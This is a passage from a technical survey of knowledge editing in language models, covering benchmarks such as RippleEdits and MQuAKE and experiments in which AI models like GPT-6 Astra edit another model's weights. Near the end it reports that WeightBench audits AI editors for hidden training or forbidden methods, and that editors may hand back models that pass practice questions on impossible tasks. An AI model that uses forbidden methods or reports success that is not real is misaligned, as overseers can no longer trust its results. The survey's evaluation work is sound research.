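Developers also compress models to make them cheaper to run, by storing each weight with fewer bits (quantisation) or setting some weights to zero (pruning). Both can disturb the small changes that an edit makes. In *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024) made batches of 50 zsRE edits to Llama 3 with MEMIT, LoRA or fine-tuning, and compressed the model either before or after editing.

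Edits from all three methods got worse as compression increased. When quantisation reduced the weights from their original sixteen bits, the steepest losses came between four bits and two. Edits made with LoRA or fine-tuning were lost much faster when the model was pruned after editing than when it was pruned before, so an operator who plans to prune should usually edit last. For quantisation, the better order depends on the technique. Of two widely used ones, GPTQ worked better when editing came first, and AWQ when quantisation came first.

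Kolbeinsson and colleagues found that scores on MMLU, a general test, were a poor guide to whether edits and compression had worked together, so operators need to test the edited facts on the compressed model that users will receive. Facts stored as text avoid much of this trouble, because software can add the same sentence to the prompt of any version of the model. A GRACE codebook probably doesn't avoid it, because its keys are internal vectors that later training and compression can both shift.

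## Whether the consequences of a changed fact follow: RippleEdits and MQuAKE

If an edit changes the British prime minister from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak, the model should also change its answers about the prime minister's spouse and birthplace, although the edit mentions neither. CounterFact and zsRE mostly test the edited fact, in its original words or reworded. RippleEdits and MQuAKE, both from 2023, test portability, which is whether the model's answers also reflect what follows from the edited fact. Edited models did far worse on these two benchmarks.

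### RippleEdits: six tests of one edit

In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) call the further changes that an edit implies "ripple effects". Their benchmark, RippleEdits, has six tests. One example edit gives the musician Prince an extra sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

| Test | Example question | Right answer after the edit |
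|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Who is Nicholas Carminowe's sibling? | Prince, since the relation holds in both directions |
| Compositionality I | What are the professions of Prince's siblings? | Now includes Carminowe's |
| Compositionality II | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Now includes Carminowe, since Prince founded the label |
| Subject aliasing | Who are the siblings of Prince Roger Nelson? | Now includes Carminowe |
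| Preservation | Who is Prince's sibling, other than Carminowe? | Tyka Nelson, as before |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | The same as before |

The edits comprise 2,000 facts that had recently entered Wikidata and 2,000 false ones, half of which are about subjects with heavily viewed Wikipedia pages. Cohen and colleagues scored only questions that the model had answered correctly before the edit, and only edits that had worked, so failed edits don't lower any of the scores below.

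With ROME on GPT-2, accuracy averaged 26.5% for logical generalisation and about 38% for each kind of compositionality. Relation specificity was also about 38%, so ROME often changed answers it should have left alone. Accuracy was consistently high only for aliases, at 86.8% or more in every setting. On GPT-J, ROME's accuracy for logical generalisation was 53.8% for randomly chosen subjects but 5.5% for popular ones, probably because more facts depend on popular subjects.

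Cohen and colleagues got much better results by putting "Imagine that" and the new fact in front of the question. On the randomly chosen subjects, LLaMA averaged 82.5% over the six tests with this prompt and 48.7% with ROME. When it failed a question, it was also more likely to decline to answer, which an operator would usually prefer to a wrong answer. With the prompt, LLaMA declined on 71% of the questions it failed and gave a wrong answer or unrelated text on 18%. After a ROME edit, those shares were 45% and 34.5%.

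### MQuAKE: questions that take several steps

In *MQuAKE*, Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) built questions from chains of two to four Wikidata facts, where the object of each fact is the subject of the next. They kept only chains whose facts GPT-J could recall individually, and used ChatGPT to write three wordings of each question.

In one case, two false edits make James Watt the creator of the film *WALL-E* and move the University of Glasgow's headquarters to Beijing. The question is "In which city is the headquarters of the employer of WALL-E's creator located?" Before the edits, the answer is Emeryville, because Andrew Stanton created the film and his employer, Pixar, is based there. After the edits, the answer should be Beijing. To reach it, the model has to combine both edits with the unedited fact that Watt's employer was the University of Glasgow.

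The table gives the results for GPT-J, with the edits for one question at a time.

| Method | New facts recalled | Chains with every fact recalled | Questions answered | Same, with steps written out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | – | 100.0 | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 46.9 | 26.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| MEND | 73.2 | 60.4 | 8.0 | 11.7 |
| ROME | 88.3 | 84.6 | 7.4 | 19.9 |
| MEMIT | 96.2 | 91.3 | 7.0 | 11.8 |

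After MEMIT's edits, GPT-J could recall every fact in 91.3% of the chains but correctly answered only 7.0% of the questions, even though a right answer to any of the three wordings counted. The unedited model could also recall every fact, yet it answered only 40.5% of the questions correctly. The drop from 40.5% to 7.0% is therefore a fairer measure of the harm from editing than the gap between 91.3% and 7.0%.

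A second set of 1,868 questions uses real changes to Wikidata between April 2021 and April 2023. After editing with either ROME or MEMIT, GPT-J recalled all of the new facts but answered 0.3% of the questions correctly.

Writing out the steps helped ROME more on two-step questions than its average score suggests. It reached 37.3% on these, close to the unedited model's 39.5%, but only 7.7% on four-step questions, where the unedited model reached 52.4%.

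### Where the new fact gets lost

ROME and MEMIT store a fact under a key that the model computes at the subject's last token. The words "University of Glasgow" don't appear in the question about *WALL-E*, so no token in the question produces that key. The model has to work out the university internally, and by then its computation may already have passed the edited layers. Yang and Fan (2025) found in *ACE* that editing methods do particularly badly when an edit concerns an unnamed subject in the middle of a chain.

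Some methods tie an edit even more closely to the wording. *SWEA* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) looks up the subject's exact sequence of tokens and adds a stored vector to the model's input for those tokens. A single different character prevents a match, and an alias needs its own entry.

ROME's edits also work in only one direction because of how it uses keys. The edit stored the new sibling under the key for Prince, but asking for Carminowe's sibling produces the key for Carminowe, where the edit wrote nothing.

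Edits can also fail when the question does name the subject. Suppose an edit makes a woman a citizen of Japan, and a user asks who is the head of state of her country of citizenship. The model must first recall Japan, which is called the bridge, and then Japan's head of state. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) tested 213 such questions from MQuAKE on three models with seven or eight billion weights. After ordinary fine-tuning, the models recalled 97–100% of the new facts but answered only about 30% of the questions correctly. Before editing, they had answered 51–54% of the same questions correctly with the original facts. Many of the wrong answers were the bridge itself, such as "Japan" for the head of state.

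When the edited fact came last in the chain, fine-tuned models were right in 81–89% of cases, because the answer was the word the edit had trained them to produce. Such cases made up 241 of the 300 MQuAKE cases that Shi used for Qwen2.5, so a good overall score on this benchmark can hide the failure.

To find where the second step goes wrong, Shi recorded the unedited model's vector just after it processed an entity's name in a neutral sentence, such as "This is about Japan". Shi then replaced the vector at the end of the phrase describing the bridge with this one. In unedited models this helped at early and middle layers but failed at late ones, so the second step starts using the bridge around the middle of the model. Fine-tuning stores the new fact near the output. At layer 24 of 28 in Qwen2.5, where the second step finishes using the bridge, the bridge's vector was still slightly further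 from the new entity's vector than before the edit.

Swapping in only the right vector raised the accuracy of edited Qwen2.5 models from 21–28% to 54–55%. Swapping in the old entity's vector, or an unrelated one, gave an accuracy of at most 20%. This is good evidence that the models could still take the second step and lacked only a usable representation of the intermediate entity.

Shi's remedy, LEGIBLE, adds a term to the training error:

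$$\mathcal{L}_{read} = \frac{\|h - e\|^2}{\|e\|^2}$$

Here h is the edited model's vector at the end of a phrase such as "her country of citizenship", and e is the original model's vector for "Japan", both from the layer where the second step finishes reading. The term is zero when the two vectors are identical. Another term keeps the vectors for other people's citizenship from changing. Qwen2.5 then answered 71% of the 213 questions correctly, compared with 54% when it used its original facts. LEGIBLE trains LoRA matrices, so it isn't training-free. AlphaEdit was the only earlier method tested that moved the bridge towards the new entity, and the closer it moved the bridge, the more two-step questions it answered correctly.

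### Reciting a passage without knowing its facts

Some editors write a whole passage into a model instead of one triple. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Atomic-Fact Recall via Focused Views in Unstructured Knowledge Editing*, found that the edited model can often recite the passage but can't answer questions about the facts in it. After LoRA training, Llama 3.1 reproduced one set of passages perfectly when given the original prompt, but supplied the complete key phrase for only 43.8% of questions about single facts. In another test, a model edited with the fact that Charles Alfred Pillsbury was born in 1842 gave his birth year as 1850.

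Wu and colleagues trace this to teacher forcing during the edit. By the end of a passage, the correct text before each word contains so many clues that the model predicts the next sentence with little error before it has learned anything, so the correction is small. Shuffling the sentences didn't remove the pattern, which rules out the simpler explanation that passages end with easier sentences.

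Their method, FOVEATED, randomly shifts the positions that attention assigns to the earlier text during editing. This makes the earlier text less reliable, so the model has to learn more from the sentence itself. The score rose from 43.8% to 56.8%, but many facts remained inaccessible. Three of the five editors tested train weights directly, and the other two use gradients to search for internal targets, so the results don't show how much single-fact formulas such as ROME share the problem.

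### Negated questions

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, asked whether edited models learn the meaning of a new fact or only link a subject to a word. They tested nine methods from the MEMIT and AlphaEdit family, with 2,000 edits each. After changing Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue to English, they prompted the model with "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". They also edited with "is not English" and then asked what her mother tongue is. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B answered with the edit's target, here "English", after AlphaEdit's edits. A model that had learned the edit's meaning would score near zero in the last two columns.

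| Dataset | Edited "is", asked "is" | Edited "is", asked "is not" | Edited "is not", asked "is" |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 95.6 | 73.1 | 83.0 |
| zsRE | 94.2 | 87.5 | 86.8 |
| MQuAKE | 91.4 | 53.4 | 73.2 |
| WikiData CounterFact | 65.4 | 4.2 | 36.2 |

This result is less surprising given how these methods work. The models process text from left to right, so they compute the vector at "Darrieux" before they reach "is" or "is not". The edited matrix therefore receives the same key in both cases and returns the same value, which the search selected because it leads to "English". Only later computation can account for "not", and the edit does nothing to help it do so.

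Liu and colleagues conclude that all nine methods collapse on all four datasets, but their figures don't support this for the last dataset, where Llama 3 gave the target answer to the negated prompt in only 4–8% of cases. Their main results also leave out the unedited model's answers to the same negated prompts, so it is hard to say how much of the failure comes from editing and how much from the model's handling of "not".

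In their other test, which avoids negation, the model judges whether a statement such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English" is true or false. In Qwen2.5, AlphaEdit's edit success on CounterFact was 86.0%, but the model judged only 31.2% of the new statements correctly, below the 50% expected from guessing. It mostly rejected the new statements, even though it would usually complete the same sentences with the new fact. An operator who uses a model to check claims should test edits with true-or-false questions.

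### Keeping the edit as text: MeLLo and StruEdit

Zhong and colleagues proposed MeLLo, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and stores each edit as a sentence. Worked examples in the prompt show the model how to split a question into parts. The model first answers each part itself, then a search finds the most similar stored edit. If the edit contradicts the answer, the model revises the answer before going on.

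One question asks for the capital of the country where Ivanka Trump's husband is a citizen. The store contains an edit that changes Jared Kushner's citizenship to Canadian.

| Part of the question | Model's own answer | Closest stored edit | Answer carried forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is Ivanka Trump's spouse? | Jared Kushner | David Cameron is married to Samantha Cameron | Jared Kushner |
| What is Jared Kushner's country of citizenship? | United States | Jared Kushner is a citizen of Canada | Canada |
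| What is the capital city of Canada? | Ottawa | The capital city of the United States is Seattle | Ottawa |

The search always returns a result, so the model has to recognise that the Camerons' marriage is irrelevant. The edit about Kushner applies at the second step, even though the original question never names him, because his name is in the text by then. ROME's stored key has nothing to match at this step. With the bridge written out as text, the model also reads "Canada" from its first layer onwards, which is the form Shi had to insert by hand.

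When MeLLo's store held only the edits for one question, GPT-J correctly answered 38.9% of MQuAKE's questions about false facts, compared with 11.8% after MEMIT's edits. GPT-3.5 with MeLLo answered 52.1% correctly. Its score fell to 30.9% when the store held the edits for all 3,000 questions, mainly because the search found every edit a question needed in only 59.7% of cases, down from 88.1%. On questions about real changes, GPT-3.5 still answered 85.5% correctly with a full store.

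A model can also reach the right final answer after getting an intermediate step wrong. *PokeMQA* (2023) therefore adds a stricter score, which counts an answer as correct only if every intermediate answer is correct too.

StruEdit (Bi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) goes further and discards the model's own intermediate answers. Suppose the question is who is married to the creator of *WWE Velocity*, and an edit has replaced Vince McMahon with Stan Lee as the creator. The model writes out its reasoning as usual. StruEdit then keeps only the starting point, *WWE Velocity*, and the relations "created by" and "spouse". It follows these through a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts, from *WWE Velocity* to Stan Lee and then to Joan Lee. If the graph uses "married to" instead of "spouse", the model chooses the closest match.

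On Llama 2 7B, with all the edits in place at once, StruEdit answered 52.1% of the questions, compared with 10.8% for MeLLo and 3.1% for MEMIT. The comparison favors StruEdit because Bi and colleagues built its graph from MQuAKE's own facts. The graph therefore contained both the edited and unedited facts each question needed, while MeLLo had to get the unedited ones from the model. StruEdit suits an operator who already maintains a reliable database of the relevant facts, but it cannot look up answers to questions the database doesn't cover.

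### Models that reason at length

Newer models often reason at length in writing before they answer. This should help an edit spread, as MeLLo does, because the model writes the bridge down and reads it back as text. The failures Shi reports all come from questions answered without written steps. The gains from written steps in MQuAKE also support this, but they come from a 2021 model and disappear on longer chains.

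There is still little direct evidence on reasoning models. In *KnowledgeSmith*, Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used AlphaEdit on thirteen models with 1 to 123 billion weights, including QwQ-32B and a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which both reason at length. They arranged facts from economics, physics, history and biology in hierarchies, from broad concepts to single instances, and asked multiple-choice questions, some of them reversed or multi-step.

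Across the models as a group, they found that edits often spread too far and altered related facts that should have stayed the same, especially when the edit concerned a broad concept. Adding more edits could also make a model contradict itself, an effect they call consistency collapse, and facts about history were harder to change than those about some other subjects. RippleEdits and MQuAKE mostly reveal edits that spread too little, so an operator has to test for both problems.

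*Reason-KE++* (2025) describes two problems with supplying edits as text to a model that reasons. The model can reach an answer by a shortcut that skips the proper steps, and the supplied edits may include irrelevant ones.

### Which answers ought to change

All these tests assume that someone knows what follows from an edit. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that often nobody does. They compare editing with belief revision, the branch of philosophy that studies how a rational agent should respond to new information, and that field has no single accepted theory. If a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, both might be American, both Canadian, or both something else. An edit that puts the Space Needle in London comes with no source or context, so it's unclear whether someone moved the tower or it always stood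 there. A rational agent's conclusions should also depend on its prior beliefs, which editing tests don't check.

A RippleEdits rule that siblings have the same mother illustrates the difficulty. Applied to the edit about Prince, the rule could change Carminowe's mother to Prince's, or Prince's mother to Carminowe's. The benchmark's correct answer keeps Prince's mother the same, which is sensible, but nothing in the edit requires it. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to determine automatically which facts an edit should affect.

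The objection is strongest for false edits, which researchers use because they are easy to generate. When a real prime minister takes office, anyone can look up their spouse and birthplace. But some true updates also leave related facts unknown, as when a model learns that the prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street but doesn't learn where they live now.

The objection also does not excuse the failures researchers have measured. Hase and colleagues built an artificial setting in which the correct response to an edit can be calculated exactly. They trained a language model from scratch on sentences generated from Wikidata, and fitted a Bayesian model to the same data, which updates probabilities by the rules of probability theory. After an edit, the language model's probabilities for related facts consistently differed from the Bayesian model's.

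An operator doesn't need a general theory to specify one edit. Luo and colleagues' formal definition of an update uses two lists of questions, and a practical specification could do the same:

$$d\big(p_{new}(x),\, q(x)\big) \le \eta \;\text{ for } x \in Q^+, \qquad d\big(p_{new}(x),\, p_{old}(x)\big) \le \varepsilon \;\text{ for } x \in Q^-$$

Q⁺ is the set of questions whose answers should change, q gives the answers wanted for them, and Q⁻ is the set of questions whose answers should stay the same. The function d measures how far two sets of answer probabilities differ, and η and ε set how much difference the operator will accept.

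For an edit that changes the president from Joe Biden to Donald Trump, Q⁺ would include questions about the president's party and spouse, and reversed, negated and true-or-false versions of the fact. Q⁻ would include questions about who was president in 2022 and what the capital is. The operator could add a third list of questions that the edit leaves open, where the model should express uncertainty. The operator could also record a date and a source for the new fact.

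If an important consequence fails its test, the operator can enter it as a separate edit. This adds one more sentence for the search to find if edits are stored as text, but if they are made in the weights, it requires another change to the matrices, with the same risk to other facts as the original edit.

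## One AI model editing another's weights: GPT-6 Astra and Qwen

ROME, MEMIT and UltraEdit all follow formulas that people derived in advance. *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2 November 2026) reports an edit that another language model devised. The four MIT researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make a small open model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, better at mathematics without computing gradients or running a training loop.

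Astra changed 131,072 of Qwen's 0.8 billion weights, or 0.016%. Qwen's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. The researchers call this weight-space programming, in which a general-purpose language model works out what parts of a network compute and rewrites the weights. The edit changed Qwen's reasoning rather than its knowledge, but a model that can repair a fault in another model's weights might also be able to correct a false statement.

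### Qwen's loops

Qwen3.5-0.8B has a thinking mode, in which it writes out its reasoning before it answers. Small models of this kind often get stuck repeating the same few lines, and according to Qwen's documentation, this one does too. On MATH-500, 93.0% of its answers reached the 32,768-token limit.

Astra had a set of practice problems and a Python session containing Qwen's weights. It could run Qwen up to 50 times, each time on a batch that could hold hundreds of examples. According to *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), the prompt mentioned looping as a possible problem but didn't suggest a fix. Franzen reports that Astra ran Python 80 times over 158 turns of conversation. It finished after 20.3 hours, though for 4.7 of those it was only waiting for a service to come back.

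### Subtracting one direction

The researchers released their complete logs, and *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026) uses them to explain the edit step by step.

Astra first wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a productive piece of reasoning and a version of the same reasoning stuck in a loop. Astra ran all eight texts through Qwen and recorded the vector for each token at one layer. It then subtracted the average vector for the productive texts from the average for the looping ones and scaled the result to length one to get a direction u. When Qwen loops, its internal vectors shift along u.

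Astra then edited the last matrix of the MLP in layers 15 and 19, the same kind of matrix that ROME edits. In Qwen it has 3,584 columns of 1,024 numbers each, and the layer's output is a weighted sum of those columns. Each edited column w became

$$w \to w - a\,(u \cdot w)\,u$$

The number u·w measures how far the column points along u. With a = 1, the edit removes that part of the column, so the column no longer pushes Qwen towards looping. With a larger a, the edit reverses the push. If u = (0, 1), w = (3, 2) and a = 6, the new column is (3, 2 − 12) = (3, −10). The first component is unchanged, and the second now pushes away from looping five times as hard as it previously pushed towards it.

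Astra chose the strength and the columns by trial and error on practice problems.

| Edit to layers 15 and 19 | Accuracy on practice problems |
|---|---|
| None | about 9% |
| Every column, a = 1 | 33% |
| Every column, a = 2 | 43% |
| Every column, a = 3 | 48% |
| A random direction instead of u | 12.5% |
| 64 columns per layer, a = 6 | 55% |

Each trial used a fresh batch of problems, so the smaller differences could be chance. The random-direction row is the most informative because it shows that disturbing these layers helps little unless the change is along u. The final edit changed the 64 columns in each layer that had written the most u on looping text, for a total of 2 × 64 × 1,024 = 131,072 weights.

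### An obstacle removed

The table gives the results for Qwen before and after the final edit. GSM8K consists of school-level word problems, and IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions, such as to use a required format.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| GSM8K | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| IFEval | 21.0% | 62.3% |
| MATH-500 answers that hit the token limit | 93.0% | 33.1% |

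Qwen originally finished only 7% of its answers, so it would have scored badly however good its mathematics was. Its original score was slightly above 7%, so a few unfinished answers presumably received credit. Finishing more answers also improved its instruction following, although Astra had worked on mathematics problems.

Takehi and colleagues acknowledge that the edit removed an obstacle and added no mathematical ability. They had Astra try the same task on Gemma 3 270M, a Google model that rarely loops, and Gemma's score rose from 6.8% to at most 7.7%. This small gain supports their interpretation, though Gemma 3 270M is a third of Qwen's size and may have had less mathematical ability for an edit to uncover.

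Settings were also part of the obstacle. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) reports that the unedited Qwen scored 44–52% in an independent rerun with thinking mode switched off, which is its default. An operator who wanted only right answers could have got about as many without editing the weights.

Critics also questioned how much Astra understood from reading weights. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, argues that a capable human researcher could do everything in the study. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, points out that Astra worked from raw numbers alone only on networks of 17,000 to 172,000 weights. It used Python for every language model, and for Qwen it could also run the model and see the results. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about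 Neural Network's Weights* (2026) warns that an edit which raises a benchmark score may come from this kind of trial and error rather than from understanding.

In another of the MIT experiments, Astra had to tell which of two Gemma models had been made sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree with users. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, reports that Astra failed in all four attempts from the weights alone. Once it could see the models' attention patterns, it picked correctly in all three pairs, which would happen one time in eight by guessing. So there is little reason yet to expect such an editor to find an unwanted change in a language model by inspecting its weights.

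### The same edit as activation steering

Activation steering changes a model's behaviour while it runs. Software adds a vector to the model's internal vectors and leaves the weights alone. To find the vector, researchers commonly run the model on two contrasting sets of texts and take the difference between the averages. In the simplest version, they then add a fixed amount c of that direction at every token:

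$$x \to x + c\,u$$

Wang and colleagues show that Astra's edit is a variant of this. Each edited column changes by a multiple of the same vector u, so the change to the whole matrix is a rank-one write like ROME's, W′ = W + uvᵀ, where the entry of v for an edited column is −a(u·w) and every other entry is zero. If h is the vector that enters the matrix, then

$$W'h = Wh + (v \cdot h)\,u$$

The edited layer therefore adds u, scaled by v·h, to its normal output. The only difference from the simple version is that this scale depends on what the model is processing.

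Wang and colleagues conclude that Astra behaved like a clever researcher applying known techniques. Its best decision was apparently to write its own short texts, which they found gave a substantially better direction than Qwen's real outputs did. The team also improved on the edit by training a vector to set how strongly to push along u, which suggests that Astra's v was usable but not the best available.

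The two forms differ mainly in what an operator needs to apply and undo them. Steering needs software that can alter a running model, but the operator can switch the steering off at any time. An edited matrix works in any program that loads the model, but undoing the edit requires a copy of the original weights or a record of the change.

### Cheaper routes to the same result

Astra found u in 15 minutes, then spent about eight hours choosing v. Barry noticed that this second choice is a standard kind of problem, a linear program, which asks for the smallest or largest value of a linear quantity under linear constraints. He labelled tokens from Qwen's own outputs as looping or productive and recorded the vector h that entered the matrix at each one. The program then finds the v that minimises

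$$\sum_j |v_j|$$

subject to

$$v \cdot h \le -\delta \;\text{ on looping tokens}, \qquad |v \cdot h| \le \varepsilon \;\text{ on productive tokens}$$

The first condition pushes looping text away from u by at least δ, and the second leaves productive text almost unchanged. Suppose there are only two columns, a looping token has h = (1, 2), a productive token has h = (1, 0), δ is 1 and ε is 0. The productive token requires the first entry of v to be zero, and the looping token then requires the second to be −0.5 or lower. Minimising the sum of absolute values gives v = (0, −0.5), so only the second column changes. This kind of minimisation tends to produce zeros, so the program selects which columns to edit as well as how strongly to edit them. With real data no v meets every condition, so Barry's version adds a penalty for each violation.

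He limited the edit to eight columns per layer, an eighth of Astra's number. Solving the program took about a minute each time.

| Edit | Weights changed | MATH-500 | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 7.0 | 14.1 | 22.9 |
| Astra's | 130,188 | 50.9 | 68.2 | 61.9 |
| Linear program, Astra's u | 16,291 | 51.7 | 69.6 | 59.7 |
| Linear program, u from Qwen's own outputs | 16,271 | 47.8 | 65.4 | 60.4 |

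A simple repetition detector produced the labels for the last row, so no language model helped find that direction. Both versions still edited the two layers that Astra picked, so the result depends partly on Astra's search. The table also shows that Astra's edit works outside the original laboratory.

Training with gradients is another method that takes little compute. In *A Bias in Disguise*, Syed (2026) trained between 140 and 139,750 of Qwen's weights on the model's own correct answers, which took two to nine minutes on one graphics card. With a limit of 4,096 tokens per answer, accuracy rose from 15.4% to between 39.0% and 45.5%. It rose to only 16.3% when 1,398 randomly chosen weights were trained. Part of the trained change also worked as steering, since adding three fixed vectors to the unedited model matched the accuracy of an edit confined to a few components.

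Under the original rules, which allow up to 32,768 tokens, Syed found that Astra's edit scored 52.1% and the trained ones about 45.6%. The trained edits scored higher at every limit up to 16,000 tokens. At 4,096 tokens, they scored 39.5% and Astra's scored 6.7%. Astra's edit evidently lets Qwen finish, but only after more tokens than it needs with the trained edits. Combining Astra's edit with a trained one at half strength scored 62.2% and used half as many tokens as Astra's alone.

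Astra's success may also have been partly luck. The MIT researchers made only one run for each budget of forward passes, so we don't know how often Astra would do as well with 50 passes. Maier notes that a larger budget didn't always help. With 25 passes instead of 50, Astra's edits brought the MATH-500 score to only 14.1% and the IFEval score to 39.9%, below the 49.0% it reached on IFEval with 10 passes.

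### Asking an editor to change a fact

One direction can capture the cause of loops, and it is the same for every question. But an edit that corrects a false statement about a company's chief executive must not affect the rest of what the model knows about the company. *IWIBench* (von Csefalvay, Doma and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of edit and nine others, such as making a model avoid certain words or answer in French by default.

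The model to be edited was Gemma 3 4B. Editors could read weights, write weights, run the model and inspect its internal numbers, but they had no Python and no gradients. Ten editor configurations, which include one model at three levels of reasoning effort, each attempted the same thirty tasks, three of each kind. After an editor submitted its changes, software tested the edited model on questions the editor hadn't seen. If b and e are the shares of target questions answered correctly before and after the edit, and r is the share of previously correct control answers that stayed correct, the score is

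$$\max\left(0, \frac{e-b}{1-b}\right) \times r$$

An edit scores zero if it does nothing or if it achieves its aim by ruining everything else. The table gives the average score for the three "local factual update" tasks. The controls are pooled over all thirty tasks, and Gemma originally got 2,288 controls right.

| Editor | Local factual update | Controls retained |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.667 | 2,268 |
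| GPT-6.1 Sol, high effort | 0.667 | 2,246 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, medium effort | 0.667 | 2,222 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, low effort | 0.544 | 2,247 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.322 | 2,177 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0 | 2,236 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 2,126 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 0 | 2,141 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0 | 2,060 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0 | 2,288 |

Astra retained 99.1% of the controls across all its tasks. GLM 5.3 retained all of them, but it changed the number of correct target answers in only two of the thirty tasks, so a perfect control score can mean that an editor changed almost nothing.

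The factual scores are based on very little evidence. The three tasks contain nine target questions, and Gemma answered none of them correctly before the edits. A score of 0.667 corresponds to six right answers with no controls lost. Even if the nine questions were independent, six successes would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 30% to 93%. Each editor also made only one attempt per task. The results show that an AI editor can sometimes change a fact in a four-billion-weight model without gradients, but not how reliably it can do so. Von Csefalvay and colleagues also didn't run ROME or MEMIT on the same tasks for comparison.

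One of Astra's edits changed Gemma's answer for who was chief executive of Intel on 1 March 2026 from Pat Gelsinger to Lip-Bu Tan. The first attempt made Gemma repeat itself, and later attempts produced "Lipman" and then "Lip-Lip Ling" before the right name appeared. In another task, updating Canada's prime minister to Mark Carney, GPT-6.1 Sol at low effort made the edit too strong, which produced strings of "Mark", and then reduced the strength. GPT-6.1 Terra also made its edit too strong but never corrected the problem.

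These mistakes fit the way the editors worked. Astra made all 273 of its successful writes to one matrix, which Gemma uses both to turn tokens into vectors and to score possible next tokens. Each token has a row E in that matrix, and its score is the product of that row with the model's final vector h. For the Canadian edit, Astra added a small multiple c of a measured vector h\* to the row for the new answer's first token:

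$$(E + c\,h^*) \cdot h = E \cdot h + c\,(h^* \cdot h)$$

The first token of the new name now gets a higher score whenever h resembles h\*. If c is too large, the model picks the same token again at the next step, which explains "Mark Mark". The new name may also appear in answers to other questions that produce a similar h.

Astra found an instance of this and, when it submitted the Intel edit, warned that answers about the company's earlier chief executives could be affected. The benchmark's controls for factual edits cover the company's other attributes, neighbouring entities and unrelated uses of the new answer's tokens, but not past office-holders. If the 0.667 does reflect full retention, the controls failed to detect the problem Astra had reported. For any fact that changes over time, an operator should add questions with earlier dates to the locality test.

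A raised token score also gives the model no new fact to reason from, so portability is probably poor. IWIBench doesn't report portability separately.

Some uses only require removing an answer. In the "selective factual withholding" tasks, the edited model had to reply "I withhold that association" when asked one question, such as what the capital of Italy is, and still answer related ones. GPT-6.1 Sol did this for all nine target questions at high effort, six at medium and two at low. Astra did it for three. But Sol's average score on the other nine kinds of task fell as effort rose.

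An edit can also work on the practice prompts but on little else. In one task, Astra had to make Gemma return names in a structured format, such as {"resident": "Owen Brooks"}, when the prompt didn't request that format. By the end of the session, Gemma did so on the practice prompts. The final test used different wording to request the name, and Gemma returned all 64 names correctly but none in the required format.

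*Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) found the same weakness in a larger comparison of four editors across six tasks and three model families. Each editor received sixteen examples and could run the model at most fifty times. The edits usually left general language ability intact but, like GRACE's, did badly on generality, meaning they didn't carry over to other wordings of the prompt.

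### Repairs that don't work and edits that can't

Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026), in *WeightBench*, set AI editors 42 tasks under tighter control. Software counted every time an editor ran the model and searched the logs for hidden training or other forbidden methods. A task's score starts from the improvement S⁺, between 0 and 1, and shrinks with any damage D to other abilities:

$$S = S^{+} \cdot e^{-2.23\,D} \cdot (\text{small deductions for edit size and computation})$$

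An edit that achieves the whole improvement but costs 10 percentage points on a general test such as MMLU scores about 0.8.

On the 13 repair tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.404, Claude Sonnet 5.5 0.381, Claude Haiku 5.5 0.300 and DeepSeek v4-flash 0.187. GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 0.571, but it attempted only nine tasks and skipped the four that involve reasoning loops like Qwen's. On those four, Opus scored above zero on three, Sonnet on one, and Haiku and DeepSeek on none. GPT-6 Astra wasn't tested.

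These averages overstate how well the editors repair language models, because the repair tasks also include small networks that control simulated objects. Marasini and colleagues report that no editor came close to a gradient-fitted repair of a language model, and that most couldn't make a targeted fix without harming the model's general ability. But for half of the 42 tasks, the solution that proves a repair is possible used access the editors didn't have, such as gradients. The scores are also lower bounds, because the audit gives every suspicious run a zero until a person has reviewed it, and nobody had yet reviewed any.

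Five further tasks test whether an editor recognises impossible requests. Some ask for an edit that would need knowledge the model never had, and the right response is to leave the weights alone. Others look similar but have a solution. The three Claude models scored between 0.485 and 0.500 on each task, about what random guessing would give. GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 0.260 and DeepSeek 0.181.

ROME and the Intel edit show that a single fact can be added to a model. Larger requests may be impossible, such as teaching a model the contents of a new tax law by changing a handful of weights. An operator can't count on the editor to refuse such a request. The editor may return a changed model, perhaps one that passes the practice questions, without detecting that the task was impossible.

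### Models that edit themselves

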